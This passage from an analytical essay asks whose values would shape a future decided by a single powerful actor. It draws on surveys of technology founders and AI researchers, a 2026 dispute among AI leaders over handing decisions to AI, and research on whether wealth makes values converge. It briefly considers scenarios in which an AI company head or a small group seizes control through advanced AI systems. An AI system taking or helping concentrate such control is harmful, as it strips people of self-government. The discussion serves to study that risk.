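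In two surveys, Japanese respondents showed little desire for very long lives. Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed 5,000 people in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan, and only the Japanese wanted to die younger than their country's life expectancy. In a survey of about 1,000 Japanese adults reported in Alabama Public Radio's *Would you like to live beyond 100?* (2023), 72% of men and 84% of women didn't want to live past 100, most commonly because they didn't want to burden their families or others. This disagreement is as much about means as ends, because someone who was still healthy at 150 and had a robot to do the housework wouldn't burden anyone. Some of the gap between Japan and other countries might therefore close under any ruler who could cure the diseases of old age.

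### Exploring space and settling it

Space exploration is popular, at least in the United States. Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026) found that 69% of Americans get excited about it, and The Independent's *Growing number of Americans want astronauts to visit Mars* (2025) reports a poll in which 65% supported missions to Mars. Much of this enthusiasm may be about rivalry with other countries, since Pew Research Center found that 69% of Americans think it essential that the United States remain a world leader in space. But Global Strategy Group's *The Next Fronter* (2026) found that most voters were comfortable with current spending on space but hesitant to increase it without a compelling reason.

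TU Dresden's *Publication in Acta Astronautica* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 2,000 people in the nine countries with the largest space budgets. People in China and India tended to prefer crewed missions, while Europeans and Americans preferred cheaper robotic ones. But people in every country gave the highest priority to work that helps the Earth, such as monitoring the climate and watching for asteroids, well ahead of the Moon and Mars.

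There is much less evidence about settlement. The closest result is an Ipsos poll in which a majority of Americans called a long-term presence on the Moon strategically important. Support for a strategic base doesn't show support for a town, and someone who wants astronauts to visit Mars may be horrified by the idea of ten billion people living there. People who preferred monitoring the climate were ranking projects for today's limited budgets, so their preference doesn't show that they want other planets left empty.

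One Australian result is relevant to the wilderness that the ruler in the first example wanted to protect. United States Studies Centre's *Looking up from down under in 2025* (2025) found that 67% of Australians thought it important to invest in space practices that protect the environments of both Earth and space, and only 7% disagreed. Many of them were probably thinking of debris in orbit, but nothing in the answers suggests that people think damage in space doesn't matter.

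### Green and science-fiction utopias

All these surveys cover one technology at a time. *Greens or Space Invaders* (2020), by Fernando and colleagues, is a rare study of how people react to whole ideal societies. It compared two common kinds of utopia, a green one built around ecology and a science-fiction one built around technology. Participants who had the green utopia in mind expected it to have other good features, such as warmth and positive emotions. Those who liked it tended to be more willing to work for social change, and some acted on this. The science-fiction utopia was associated with low motivation.

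People's motivation to work toward the green future doesn't show that most would choose it. A person might love the idea of a city on Mars but do nothing about it because building one is a job for engineers, whereas anybody can plant a tree or join a protest. The more useful finding is that people imagined the green society as warm without being told it was. If they assume that a technological future would be cold, they may reject it for that reason and not because of the technology. A ruler could prove them wrong by building a technological society where people have close families and friends.

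### A ruler who expands and a ruler who conserves

Suppose an *expander* fills every galaxy he can reach with enhanced and uploaded minds. A *conserver* keeps human beings and nature as they are and leaves the rest of the universe alone.

Most people in these surveys would have complaints about both rulers. The conserver, if he applied his principle strictly, would forbid the gene editing that most people accept for sick babies and the long, healthy lives that most Americans seem to want. The expander would create enhanced people, which majorities in nearly all of Pew's 20 places consider a misuse of technology. The typical respondent seems to want people to be healthier and live longer but remain recognisably human, and neither ruler aims for that.

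The expander could satisfy many of his critics by leaving the whole Milky Way to unenhanced people and wild nature, and he would give up almost nothing of what he values. A woman who wants forests, children and old-fashioned human neighbours might then get nearly everything she wants. The conserver can't make a similar offer, because a single galaxy would be worth almost nothing to supporters of the expander whose values are linear.

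But the offer of one galaxy works only for people whose demands are personal or have diminishing returns. Someone who thinks turning people into software is wrong wherever it happens would still see wrongdoing in billions of other galaxies. Laakasuo's scale suggests that such people may exist, since it measures whether participants think the scientist's act should be illegal, not just whether they would do the same.

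Someone who can't decide between the two rulers has one reason to prefer the conserver, which is that settling a galaxy can't be undone, while an untouched one can still be settled later. This matters only if the conserver or his successors might change their minds.

### What people could choose for themselves

A tolerant ruler could let each adult decide whether to take a memory-enhancing drug, upload their mind, stop ageing or move to Mars. This would settle many of the disagreements in the surveys. For example, the 16% of Japanese people who want to live forever could do so, while the others could still die at 85.

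Parents' choices are harder, because the child has to live with an edited gene that someone else chose. Waiting until the child is old enough to decide would help with any improvement that also works in adults. Competition could also put pressure on people who don't want enhancement. If most parents in a town enhanced their children's intelligence, a couple who refused might worry that their daughter would never find interesting work. A ruler could guarantee her a good income, but he couldn't make her and her classmates equally intelligent without changing her or them.

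Free choices about uploading could also decide who inhabits the future. If a million people uploaded themselves and every uploaded mind copied itself once a year, uploads would outnumber a human population of 10 billion after 14 years. A ruler would then have to decide whether every copy gets a vote and an equal share of resources. If so, people who hadn't uploaded would hold a minority of the votes and resources. If not, some copies would be denied a vote or an equal share.

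Longer lives have a similar effect on children. On a planet that stays full at 10 billion people, if everyone lives for 100 years, 100 million babies are born each year and 15% of people are under 15. If everyone lives for 10,000 years, a million babies are born each year and 0.15% of people are under 15. The nurse wanted towns full of families, but she could end up in a town with hardly any children, even though everybody in it had only chosen not to die. Settling more planets would make room for more births until there were none left to settle.

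Letting each person choose whether to move to space doesn't settle which planets stay wild. People could agree on a procedure for dividing the planets, and there is some support for following rules. TU Dresden reports that majorities in the nine countries want their governments to comply with international space law, although 17% of Indians would disregard existing treaties, compared with about 5% of people elsewhere. A treaty can stop one country from taking every planet if other countries are strong enough to enforce it, but in a future decided by one actor, they wouldn't be strong enough.

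## Placing the likely decision-makers: technology founders and AI elites

If no country were strong enough to enforce a treaty, the division of the planets would depend on who ruled. Three kinds of people seem most likely to rule. The head of an AI company might gain control through AI systems far more advanced than everyone else's. A group of senior researchers might gain control together if they could decide whom those systems obey. A head of state, who already has an army, might take over the companies.

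The average person's values are a poor guide to those of any one technology founder or AI leader. National averages hardly help, since most variation in basic values is among people in the same country. People who reach the top also differ from the average in whatever helped them get there. If 1% of people were ruthless, and ruthlessness made a person 20 times as likely to gain great power, about 17% of powerful people would be ruthless. Nobody has a good estimate of the real multiplier, and selection can also favour better traits, such as patience or curiosity.

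### American technology founders

The best survey of founders is in Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017, they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, and 691 responded. They dropped 88 who were neither American citizens nor residents, and compared the rest with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

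The founders were about as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues. Among the founders, 96% supported same-sex marriage and 79% saw abortion as a matter of personal choice. They also favoured redistribution. For example, 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.

Regulation was different. Most founders (82%) wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the general public. The FST between founders and these Democrats on unions is about 0.17, slightly more than the average distance between the United States and China across the World Values Survey. (A single question with an unusually large gap isn't really comparable to an average over many questions, but the gap is clearly not small.)

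Respondents also chose which of four combinations of policies came closest to their views. These are the percentages:

| Group | Redistribute, don't tightly regulate | Redistribute and regulate | Regulate, don't redistribute | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology founders | 60 | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| Democratic donors | 35 | 63 | 1 | 2 |
| Republican donors | 21 | 3 | 2 | 75 |
| Democrats in the public | 36 | 54 | 6 | 4 |
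| Republicans in the public | 35 | 29 | 9 | 27 |
| Millionaires in the public | 30 | 32 | 9 | 29 |

Founders therefore differ from typical rich people, and few are politically libertarian. Only 23.5% said they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing except defence and policing, compared with 44% of Democrats in the general public.

Self-interest explains some of founders' dislike of regulation, but probably not all of it. When Broockman and colleagues asked founders about Uber raising fares when demand is high, 93% thought it was fair. They asked other founders about florists raising prices on holidays, where founders have no obvious stake, and 96% called that fair too. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public called the florists' price increases unfair.

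To test whether founders hold these views before they start their careers, the researchers surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of American technology companies. Among computer science students, 57% favored both redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Computer science students also agreed with founders about the florists, but their views on unions resembled those of other Democrats. So the industry seems to attract people who already like markets, while hostility to unions may come later, from running a company.

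The survey is good evidence of who enters the industry, but it doesn't show who rises to the top. The typical respondent ran a company with roughly 100 employees, whereas the head of a leading AI company has come through much tougher competition. The survey is also nearly ten years old, and most of the people contacted didn't respond. Its questions are about an economy in which people need jobs. If machines did all the work, a ruler's opinion of unions would hardly matter, but a general reluctance to restrain owners might matter a great deal.

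### The richest people in technology

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the 100 richest people in technology on a 2017 Forbes list. Of these, 94 were men, half were American and 17 came from China. Their average age was 54. The researchers approached all 100 but got only one face-to-face interview, so they counted words in tweets instead, using 49,790 from the 30 people who had verified accounts in English and the same number from ordinary American users. They also analysed charity websites and the letters of 17 people who had promised to give away at least half their wealth.

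The technology elite in the study used merit-related words in about twice as many tweets as the ordinary users did (4,633 against 2,267). Religious words made up half as large a share of their letters as of other wealthy donors' letters. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite has a meritocratic, fairly secular outlook and a contradictory attitude to democracy.

The word counts don't fully support the conclusion about merit. The list of merit words includes "great", "value" and "plus", so a tweet calling a new phone great would count toward merit. A second list, of achievement words, gave a similar result, but people can talk about achievement without thinking that winners deserve a larger share. In the fairness experiment, by contrast, participants had to decide what two workers would be paid.

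The conclusion about democracy is weaker still. In the rich group's tweets, words about power were slightly more likely to appear alongside words about money (a correlation of 0.21) and democracy (0.11), but money and democracy were practically unrelated (0.01). Two correlations that small don't imply a third, so Brockmann and colleagues are wrong to call this logically inconsistent. Among ordinary users, the correlation between money and democracy was also only 0.05.

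The researchers acknowledge that publicists may write some of the tweets, that Twitter is blocked in China, and that they can't tell strategic messages from real beliefs. The study still helps show who these people are and how little outsiders know about what they want.

### Forecasts and values

Senior AI researchers are easier to survey than billionaires, but most surveys ask them what they expect to happen rather than what they want. Two researchers might both hope that people will go on governing themselves, but if only one of them thinks AI will end up in charge regardless, they would give very different answers about the next 20 years.

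Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. The FST on the 20-year question is 0.16, about as large as the gap between founders and Democrats on unions. But *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation. Much of the gap may therefore come from different predictions, or from experts expecting to benefit more themselves.

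The experts' worry about lax regulation also contrasts with what founders said in 2017. The surveys are seven years apart and asked different questions, but a founder and a senior researcher may well want different rules for the same company. Employees also differ among themselves. Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* describes a study in which technology workers who don't develop software had more in common with other professional elites than with developers.

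*Visions, values, voices* (2025), a report by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, describes a summer 2024 survey of AI researchers, designed to study their values as well as their expectations. A Tech Brew article (2025) that appears to describe the same survey reports that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw the two as about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Their most common concerns were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%).

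The team has since published more of the results. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that over 4,000 researchers took part and that the existential threat is not what worries most of them. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named it when asked which one thing worried them most. The headline misreads that figure, because a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% could still name misinformation, which is already happening. The answers also date from 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

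Founders who predict inequality may not favor it. In a small survey reported by City Journal, about eight of 12 founders said that the top 10% would receive at least half of all income in a perfect meritocracy. Some of them may still want high taxes to reduce that inequality, as most founders in the 2017 survey did.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. These people said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems.

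Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published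 the report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

Other leaders differed in position, or at least in tone. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Elon Musk repeated his view that people will become something like pet Labradors, though he also supports technology that would connect human brains to computers. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

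Some of the disagreement is about forecasts. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says many people in the industry assume AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. He says they accept this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He adds that this isn't his preferred outcome, so counting him as a supporter of AI rule would misrepresent his values.

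Leaders who share an aim can also disagree about the risks. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, both say giving control to AI is a "terrible idea" but disagree about the risks and safeguards.

None of this shows what any of these people would do with total power, because "human control" can mean control by one human, such as a ruler whose machines obeyed only him. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes excludes such a ruler. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* probably does too, since it calls for individual freedom and praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. Wang's remark, taken alone, doesn't exclude one.

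### Placing one person

Suppose the nurse learns only that the ruler will be an American technology founder. She can sort the ruler's values into three kinds. A value is *measured* if a survey asked people like the ruler about it, *inferred* if she has to guess from a related answer, a statement or an action, and *unknown* if she has no useful evidence.

| Subject | American founders as a group | One particular founder |
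| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage and abortion | Measured: mostly liberal | Inferred from the group |
| Religion | Inferred: fairly secular | Unknown, unless they practise or discuss one |
| Fair shares | Measured for taxes, inferred for a surplus made by machines | Inferred from the group and from their giving |
| People in other countries | Measured: more concern than the public | Inferred, but weakly |
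| Animals, future people and digital minds | Unknown | Usually unknown |
| Rule by one person | Inferred: they value obedience less than most Americans | Inferred from statements and from how they run their company |
| Happiness and real experience | Unknown | Unknown |
| Enhancement, uploading and space | Unknown | Sometimes inferred from projects they pay for |
| Linear values or diminishing returns | Unknown | Unknown |

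The nurse can reliably infer one founder's view from a survey of founders only if nearly all of them agree. If she guesses that the founder supports same-sex marriage, she has a 4% chance of being wrong, assuming that the founder resembles those who took the survey. But 44% of founders said trade policy should put the wellbeing of people abroad before that of Americans, so guessing the founder's view on that question is little better than tossing a coin. Both guesses are less reliable than this in practice, because the founder who ends up ruling everyone won't be a random founder.

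The views that have been measured mostly affect whether people could live decently under this ruler, but nearly all the views that would decide what happens to the other planets are unknown. So the nurse could be fairly confident that gay couples would be free to marry and still have no idea whether she would get her towns.

Heads of state are harder to place by survey, since no study like Broockman's seems to exist for them. They do leave a long record of laws, budgets and treatment of opponents. But a president may restrict abortion to please allies, or tolerate a free press because there is no choice, and might do neither as a ruler with no rivals.

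Public statements are weak evidence for a similar reason. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week before Amodei's reply, and his rivals compete with him for customers and political support. All of them have reasons to reassure people, whatever they privately want. But assuming that a denial hides the opposite view would be just as wrong. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements that he supports handing over control to AI. But someone can describe a possible economy without wanting it, and Amodei's colleagues may disagree with him.

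Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. This test works better for safety promises than for ideals, because nobody has yet had the resources to bring about their ideal future, and secure power might change what its holder wants. Still, if a founder gave outsiders a legal right to remove her, and made sure her AI systems would obey them when they used it, that would be better evidence than any speech that she didn't want to rule alone.

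## Testing whether abundance would make values converge

Founders, presidents and nurses have all grown up in a world where most people have to worry about money. If machines made everyone rich, some of the differences in their values might fade. For instance, a father may want obedient children partly because he expects to depend on them in old age. Social scientists have argued for decades about whether wealth makes societies more alike, but they have only studied wealth on the scale of Sweden's or Singapore's, which is tiny compared with what a ruler of galaxies would have.

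### From security to freedom

*Modernization theory* holds that economic development changes people's values in a predictable direction. Karl Marx believed an early version, in which rich countries show poor ones their own future. The best-known modern version comes from Inglehart and Welzel, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), who used surveys from 81 societies. Their theory is a causal chain:

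1. Economic growth gives people more money, education, information and contacts.
2. They feel more secure and depend less on others.
3. They care more about choosing how to live and less about obeying. Strict rules on divorce, abortion and homosexuality also lose their old purpose, because people no longer need a strong family to survive.
4. They demand civil rights and a government that answers to them.

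The third step has two phases. When workers leave farms for factories, people become more secular. When they later leave factories for service jobs, they put more weight on self-expression, which is close to what Welzel calls emancipative values. The chain can also run backwards, with people becoming more willing to accept authoritarian rule when they start to fear for their survival. Welzel, Inglehart and Klingemann (2003) point out that development, emancipative values and democracy tend to occur together, regardless of which causes which.

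Values change slowly in this theory because they depend on childhood. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, attributes the change mainly to people growing up taking survival for granted. In rich countries, young people are more secular than old people and value self-expression more. Inglehart and Welzel found that generations there don't become more traditional as they age. In poor countries without much growth, young and old people give similar answers.

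If that is right, a society's values change largely because old people die and young people replace them. This weakens the hope that abundance would change a ruler's mind, because he would have formed his values before abundance arrived and nobody would replace him. If medicine also stopped ageing, hardly anyone else who grew up in scarcity would be replaced either.

Even the theory's supporters don't expect all countries to end up alike. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) compared 65 societies and found both massive change and lasting differences. A Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still affected a country's values after the country had developed. This was true even among people who didn't share the faith, since members of different religions within one country differed much less than countries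 did. Inglehart pictured countries moving in the same direction along parallel paths, without converging.

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went further and argued that there are *multiple modernities*, meaning that societies can modernize in different ways. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, illustrates this with universities. Japanese universities have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure, as American ones do, but they more often hire their own students as professors, and pay in Japan depends more on seniority. The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that old religious and civilizational divisions would return as Western power declined.

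### What happened between 1981 and 2022

Jackson and Medvedev tested these predictions in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They took the 40 questions about values that the World Values Survey had asked in all seven waves and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For each question and wave, they averaged the answers within each country and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one wave and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in a later one, the standard deviation has doubled, although their overall average is still 0.5.

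Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation across countries rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. These four questions, along with those on divorce, suicide and abortion, showed the clearest divergence, and all seven are closely related to emancipative values. On average, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa changed little.

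Talhelm puts the rise across all 40 questions at 28%, which means the variance rose by about 64%. If the between-country share for a typical question is 0.10 now, and people within each country disagreed as much at the start as they do now, the share would have been about 0.06 at the start. Most disagreement would have been between people in the same country throughout the period.

The larger percentages are less certain because the set of countries changed. Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of pairs of countries included 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, and the added countries could have widened the spread without anyone changing their mind. They therefore repeated the test with 33 countries that took part in all three decades, the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The average country was farther from the world median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but only by about one point on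 a 100-point scale, and there was no significant change after that. In the main results too, most of the divergence had happened by the fifth wave, and the spread then levelled off. So the divergence seems real, but it is small on most subjects, large on a few and no longer clearly growing.

Two pairs of countries show how differently values can develop. In this table, every answer is on a scale from 0 to 100, and "first" and "last" mean the earliest and latest surveys in each comparison:

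| Question | Countries | First | Last | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience is important in children | Australia / Pakistan | 39 / 32 | 18 / 49 | 7, then 31 |
| Divorce is justifiable | Australia / Pakistan | 45 / 10 | 74 / 15 | 35, then 59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada / Hong Kong | 49 / 29 | 74 / 44 | 20, then 30 |
| Responsibility is important in children | Canada / Hong Kong | 53 / 19 | 47 / 52 | 34, then 5 |

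Australians were at first slightly more likely than Pakistanis to value obedience. In the last row, Canada and Hong Kong moved in opposite directions, but towards each other, and ended up almost level. This is surprising because Jackson and Medvedev, and also Talhelm, use that row to show that wealth affects cultures differently.

### One path at different speeds

A defender of modernization theory can reply that countries are on the same path but started at different times. Suppose acceptance of divorce in one country rises from 10% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% at intervals of 20 years, and a second country follows exactly 20 years behind. The gap between them is 10 points when the first country reaches 20%, 30 points at both 50% and 80%, and 10 points again at 90%. Anyone who measured only the first half of this period would conclude that the countries were diverging permanently.

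Some of the evidence fits this reply well. In every wave, wealth was the best predictor of which countries had similar values. In the latest wave, its standardized effect was 0.59, compared with 0.35 for geographical closeness and 0.15 for religion. Once Jackson and Medvedev accounted for wealth and four other features of countries, they found no remaining trend towards divergence. The plateau after the fifth wave also resembles the middle of the divorce example, though it would look the same if countries had settled permanently on different values.

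Rich societies outside the West are a better test. Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose more in Canada. Hong Kong's latest score is still a little below Canada's from two decades earlier. Hong Kong could be lagging behind because many of its older people grew up much poorer than Canadians of the same age. Across Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link in Asia or Africa.

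The Gulf states look like a harder case for the theory, because wealth hasn't made them less religious. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam became part of an identity that sets Arabs apart from the West. Inglehart's work suggests another explanation. He thought the move into service jobs mattered as well as income, and a country can get rich from oil without most of its people changing how they work.

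That answer makes his theory less useful for predicting the effects of machine-made abundance. If machines did all the work, people would get rich much as citizens of an oil state do, without the kinds of jobs that accompanied value change in Europe. They also might not feel secure enough to take survival for granted if they could lose their homes by annoying the ruler.

Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike. The effect of geographical closeness has more than doubled since the first wave, when it was 0.16. Akaliyski and Welzel (*Clashing Values*, 2020) found that formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards western Europe's emancipative values between 1990 and 2014, while a gap opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours. Rulers had increasingly stressed the different religious traditions behind the two blocs. A ruler of the whole world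 could use schools and media to make everyone agree with him, but the future he chose would be no better by the values people hold now.

### Wealth as water on a seed

Talhelm offers a newer explanation for the divergence. He suggests that modernization sometimes brings out existing differences between cultures, because wealth gives people choices and they choose according to what they already value. Many people think instead that modernization affects every society in much the same way. The French historian Fernand Braudel had an idea similar to Talhelm's in 1969, when he wrote that poverty had kept medieval civilizations alike.

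His main new evidence comes from China. Rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour, and provinces that historically grew rice are still more collectivist than those that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020, while China's GDP per person rose from about $100 to about $10,000, the correlation between a province's rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. The economies of rice provinces grew slightly faster than those of wheat provinces, so if wealth simply made people individualistic, the gap should have narrowed. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, Talhelm's own summary of the research, adds that the correlation rose while people were leaving farming.

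This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism doesn't measure how far apart the provinces are, and it can rise even if the gap between them stays the same. The Chinese collectivism index also relies on behaviour such as divorce and living alone, which Talhelm himself thinks wealth changes in the same direction everywhere. He expects his model to work better for attitudes and values, which the index doesn't measure directly.

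The seed idea could still be right about differences between individuals, which matter more than differences between cultures for most values. Talhelm cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which men and women differed more in traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks in richer countries. The size of these differences had a correlation of 0.67 with GDP per person. If wealth frees people to follow their own inclinations, it might make two people from the same town, such as a nurse and a ruler, less alike.

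Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, found that the effect of wealth on disagreement within countries depends on the subject. People in richer countries disagree less about economic policy, immigration and whether men have more right to a job when work is scarce. They disagree more about a group of subjects that includes abortion and divorce, because most people in poor countries share a conservative view. This disagreement may be temporary. In Pew's figures, most Nigerians condemn homosexuality, most Swedes don't, and Americans are divided. Two random Nigerians would therefore disagree about it roughly 8% of the time, two Americans 48% and two Swedes 10%.

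Together, these studies suggest that wealth alone doesn't reliably make values converge within a few decades, though some of the widest gaps over sex and family could close over several generations. If they closed because emancipative values spread, fewer people would make universal demands, and a future decided by one actor would be less dangerous. But people who believe in free choice can still want opposite things for uninhabited planets.

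### When shared needs are met

China's hundredfold growth is among the fastest on record, but Forethought expects that advanced AI could make the people who decide society's future millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Inglehart's theory can't easily be extended to such wealth. It holds that wealth changes values by making people feel more secure, and people who already take survival for granted won't feel safer in proportion to their wealth.

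In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that extreme abundance could end the agreement that rests on a shared desire for useful goods such as health and wealth. Two people might each rank the improvements they want and find that both lists begin with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. Today's resources are too limited to achieve everything the lists share. With enough resources, those shared goals would be met, and the next item on one list might rule out the next item on the other.

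Suppose two people agree on how to spend the first $50,000 per person each year, on food, homes, medicine and schools, and disagree about how to spend anything beyond that. If the world produces $15,000 per person, they agree about how to spend all of it. If the world becomes a hundred times richer and their values stay the same, they disagree about 97% of the money. If it becomes a million times richer, they disagree about 99.9997%.

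Abundance could also weaken the pressure to conform. People who need their neighbours' help or business have a reason to share those neighbours' views, or at least pretend to, and the pretence can become sincere. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If machines provided for everybody, unusual groups would have less to lose by not conforming.

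Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that we can learn much about the future from past trends towards liberal values. Those trends may have depended on who industrialized first and who won the Second World War. They may also have lasted because liberal societies did well economically, which might no longer be true once human work has no economic value. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the trends, but it doesn't show that values will diverge, because people might keep liberal habits long after the original reasons for them had gone.

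The argument about useful goods is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting how values will change. It assumes only that people already disagree about some ends, which is hard to doubt given the evidence on religion, animals and artificial happiness.

### Enough for everyone

An optimist can accept all of this and still argue that people don't need to agree if there is enough for each of them to have what they want. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, more than two for every person alive. A devout family could have a planet of temples and an atheist could have a planet without any, using a negligible share of what is available. Forethought agrees that it would take very few resources to give people with easily satisfied values nearly everything they want, and thinks humanity should aim to do so.

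For many people this is a convincing answer. If the nurse's values have diminishing returns, she doesn't care whether she and the ruler would spend the last 97% of the world's money differently, as long as she has her towns. The answer fails for people with linear values, because two galaxies out of 20 billion is one ten-billionth of what they want. It also fails for people who object to what happens on someone else's planet. Superficial convergence may not help them. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie would probably find it easier to make a deal with Claudia than with Bob, although she and Bob would give more similar answers in a survey.

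In a one-actor future, the ruler would also have to be willing to share. Some argue that abundance would make him generous, because a person soon has all the food and houses he can enjoy, so even if he only weakly wished to help others, he would eventually spend most of his money on them. Billionaires' giving so far offers little support for this. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some of them may be planning to give more later, but a ruler with linear selfish wants, such as the one who kept buying copies of himself, would never run out of things to buy for himself.

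Abundance could also change what other people want. Someone who has never been rich may think a good house and a safe town would always be enough. After a century with them, the things she still wants will be the ones hardest to get enough of. The nurse might gladly accept one planet of towns today, but be unhappy with it once she has filled it.

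## Testing whether survey answers show considered values

The nurse can only guess what she would want after a century of filling a planet with towns, and people who answer surveys about mind uploading or living forever are guessing too. How far we can trust their answers depends partly on whether they are reporting a view they already held or forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

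A person's *considered values* are what they would value after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking them through. Survey answers don't necessarily show these values. Someone may have reported the same view since childhood without ever examining it, and an answer that changes with the wording of the question is a poor guide to what the person would want after long reflection.

### Two bets

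The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In *The Construction of Preference*, he compares such preferences to the pitches in a joke about baseball umpires, one of whom says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs like this one:

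- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 73% asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

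Suppose Daniel prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7.50. A dealer can sell him the long shot for $7.50, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.90. Daniel then owns neither bet and has lost $3.60, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, whereas people who choose between the bets focus more on the odds.

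The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result but ended up confirming it. According to Slovic, the reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday purchases, which people also make repeatedly, but they have no chance to practise choosing the long-run future.

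Reversals also occur with delayed payments, so the same people can seem patient or impatient depending on the question. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.
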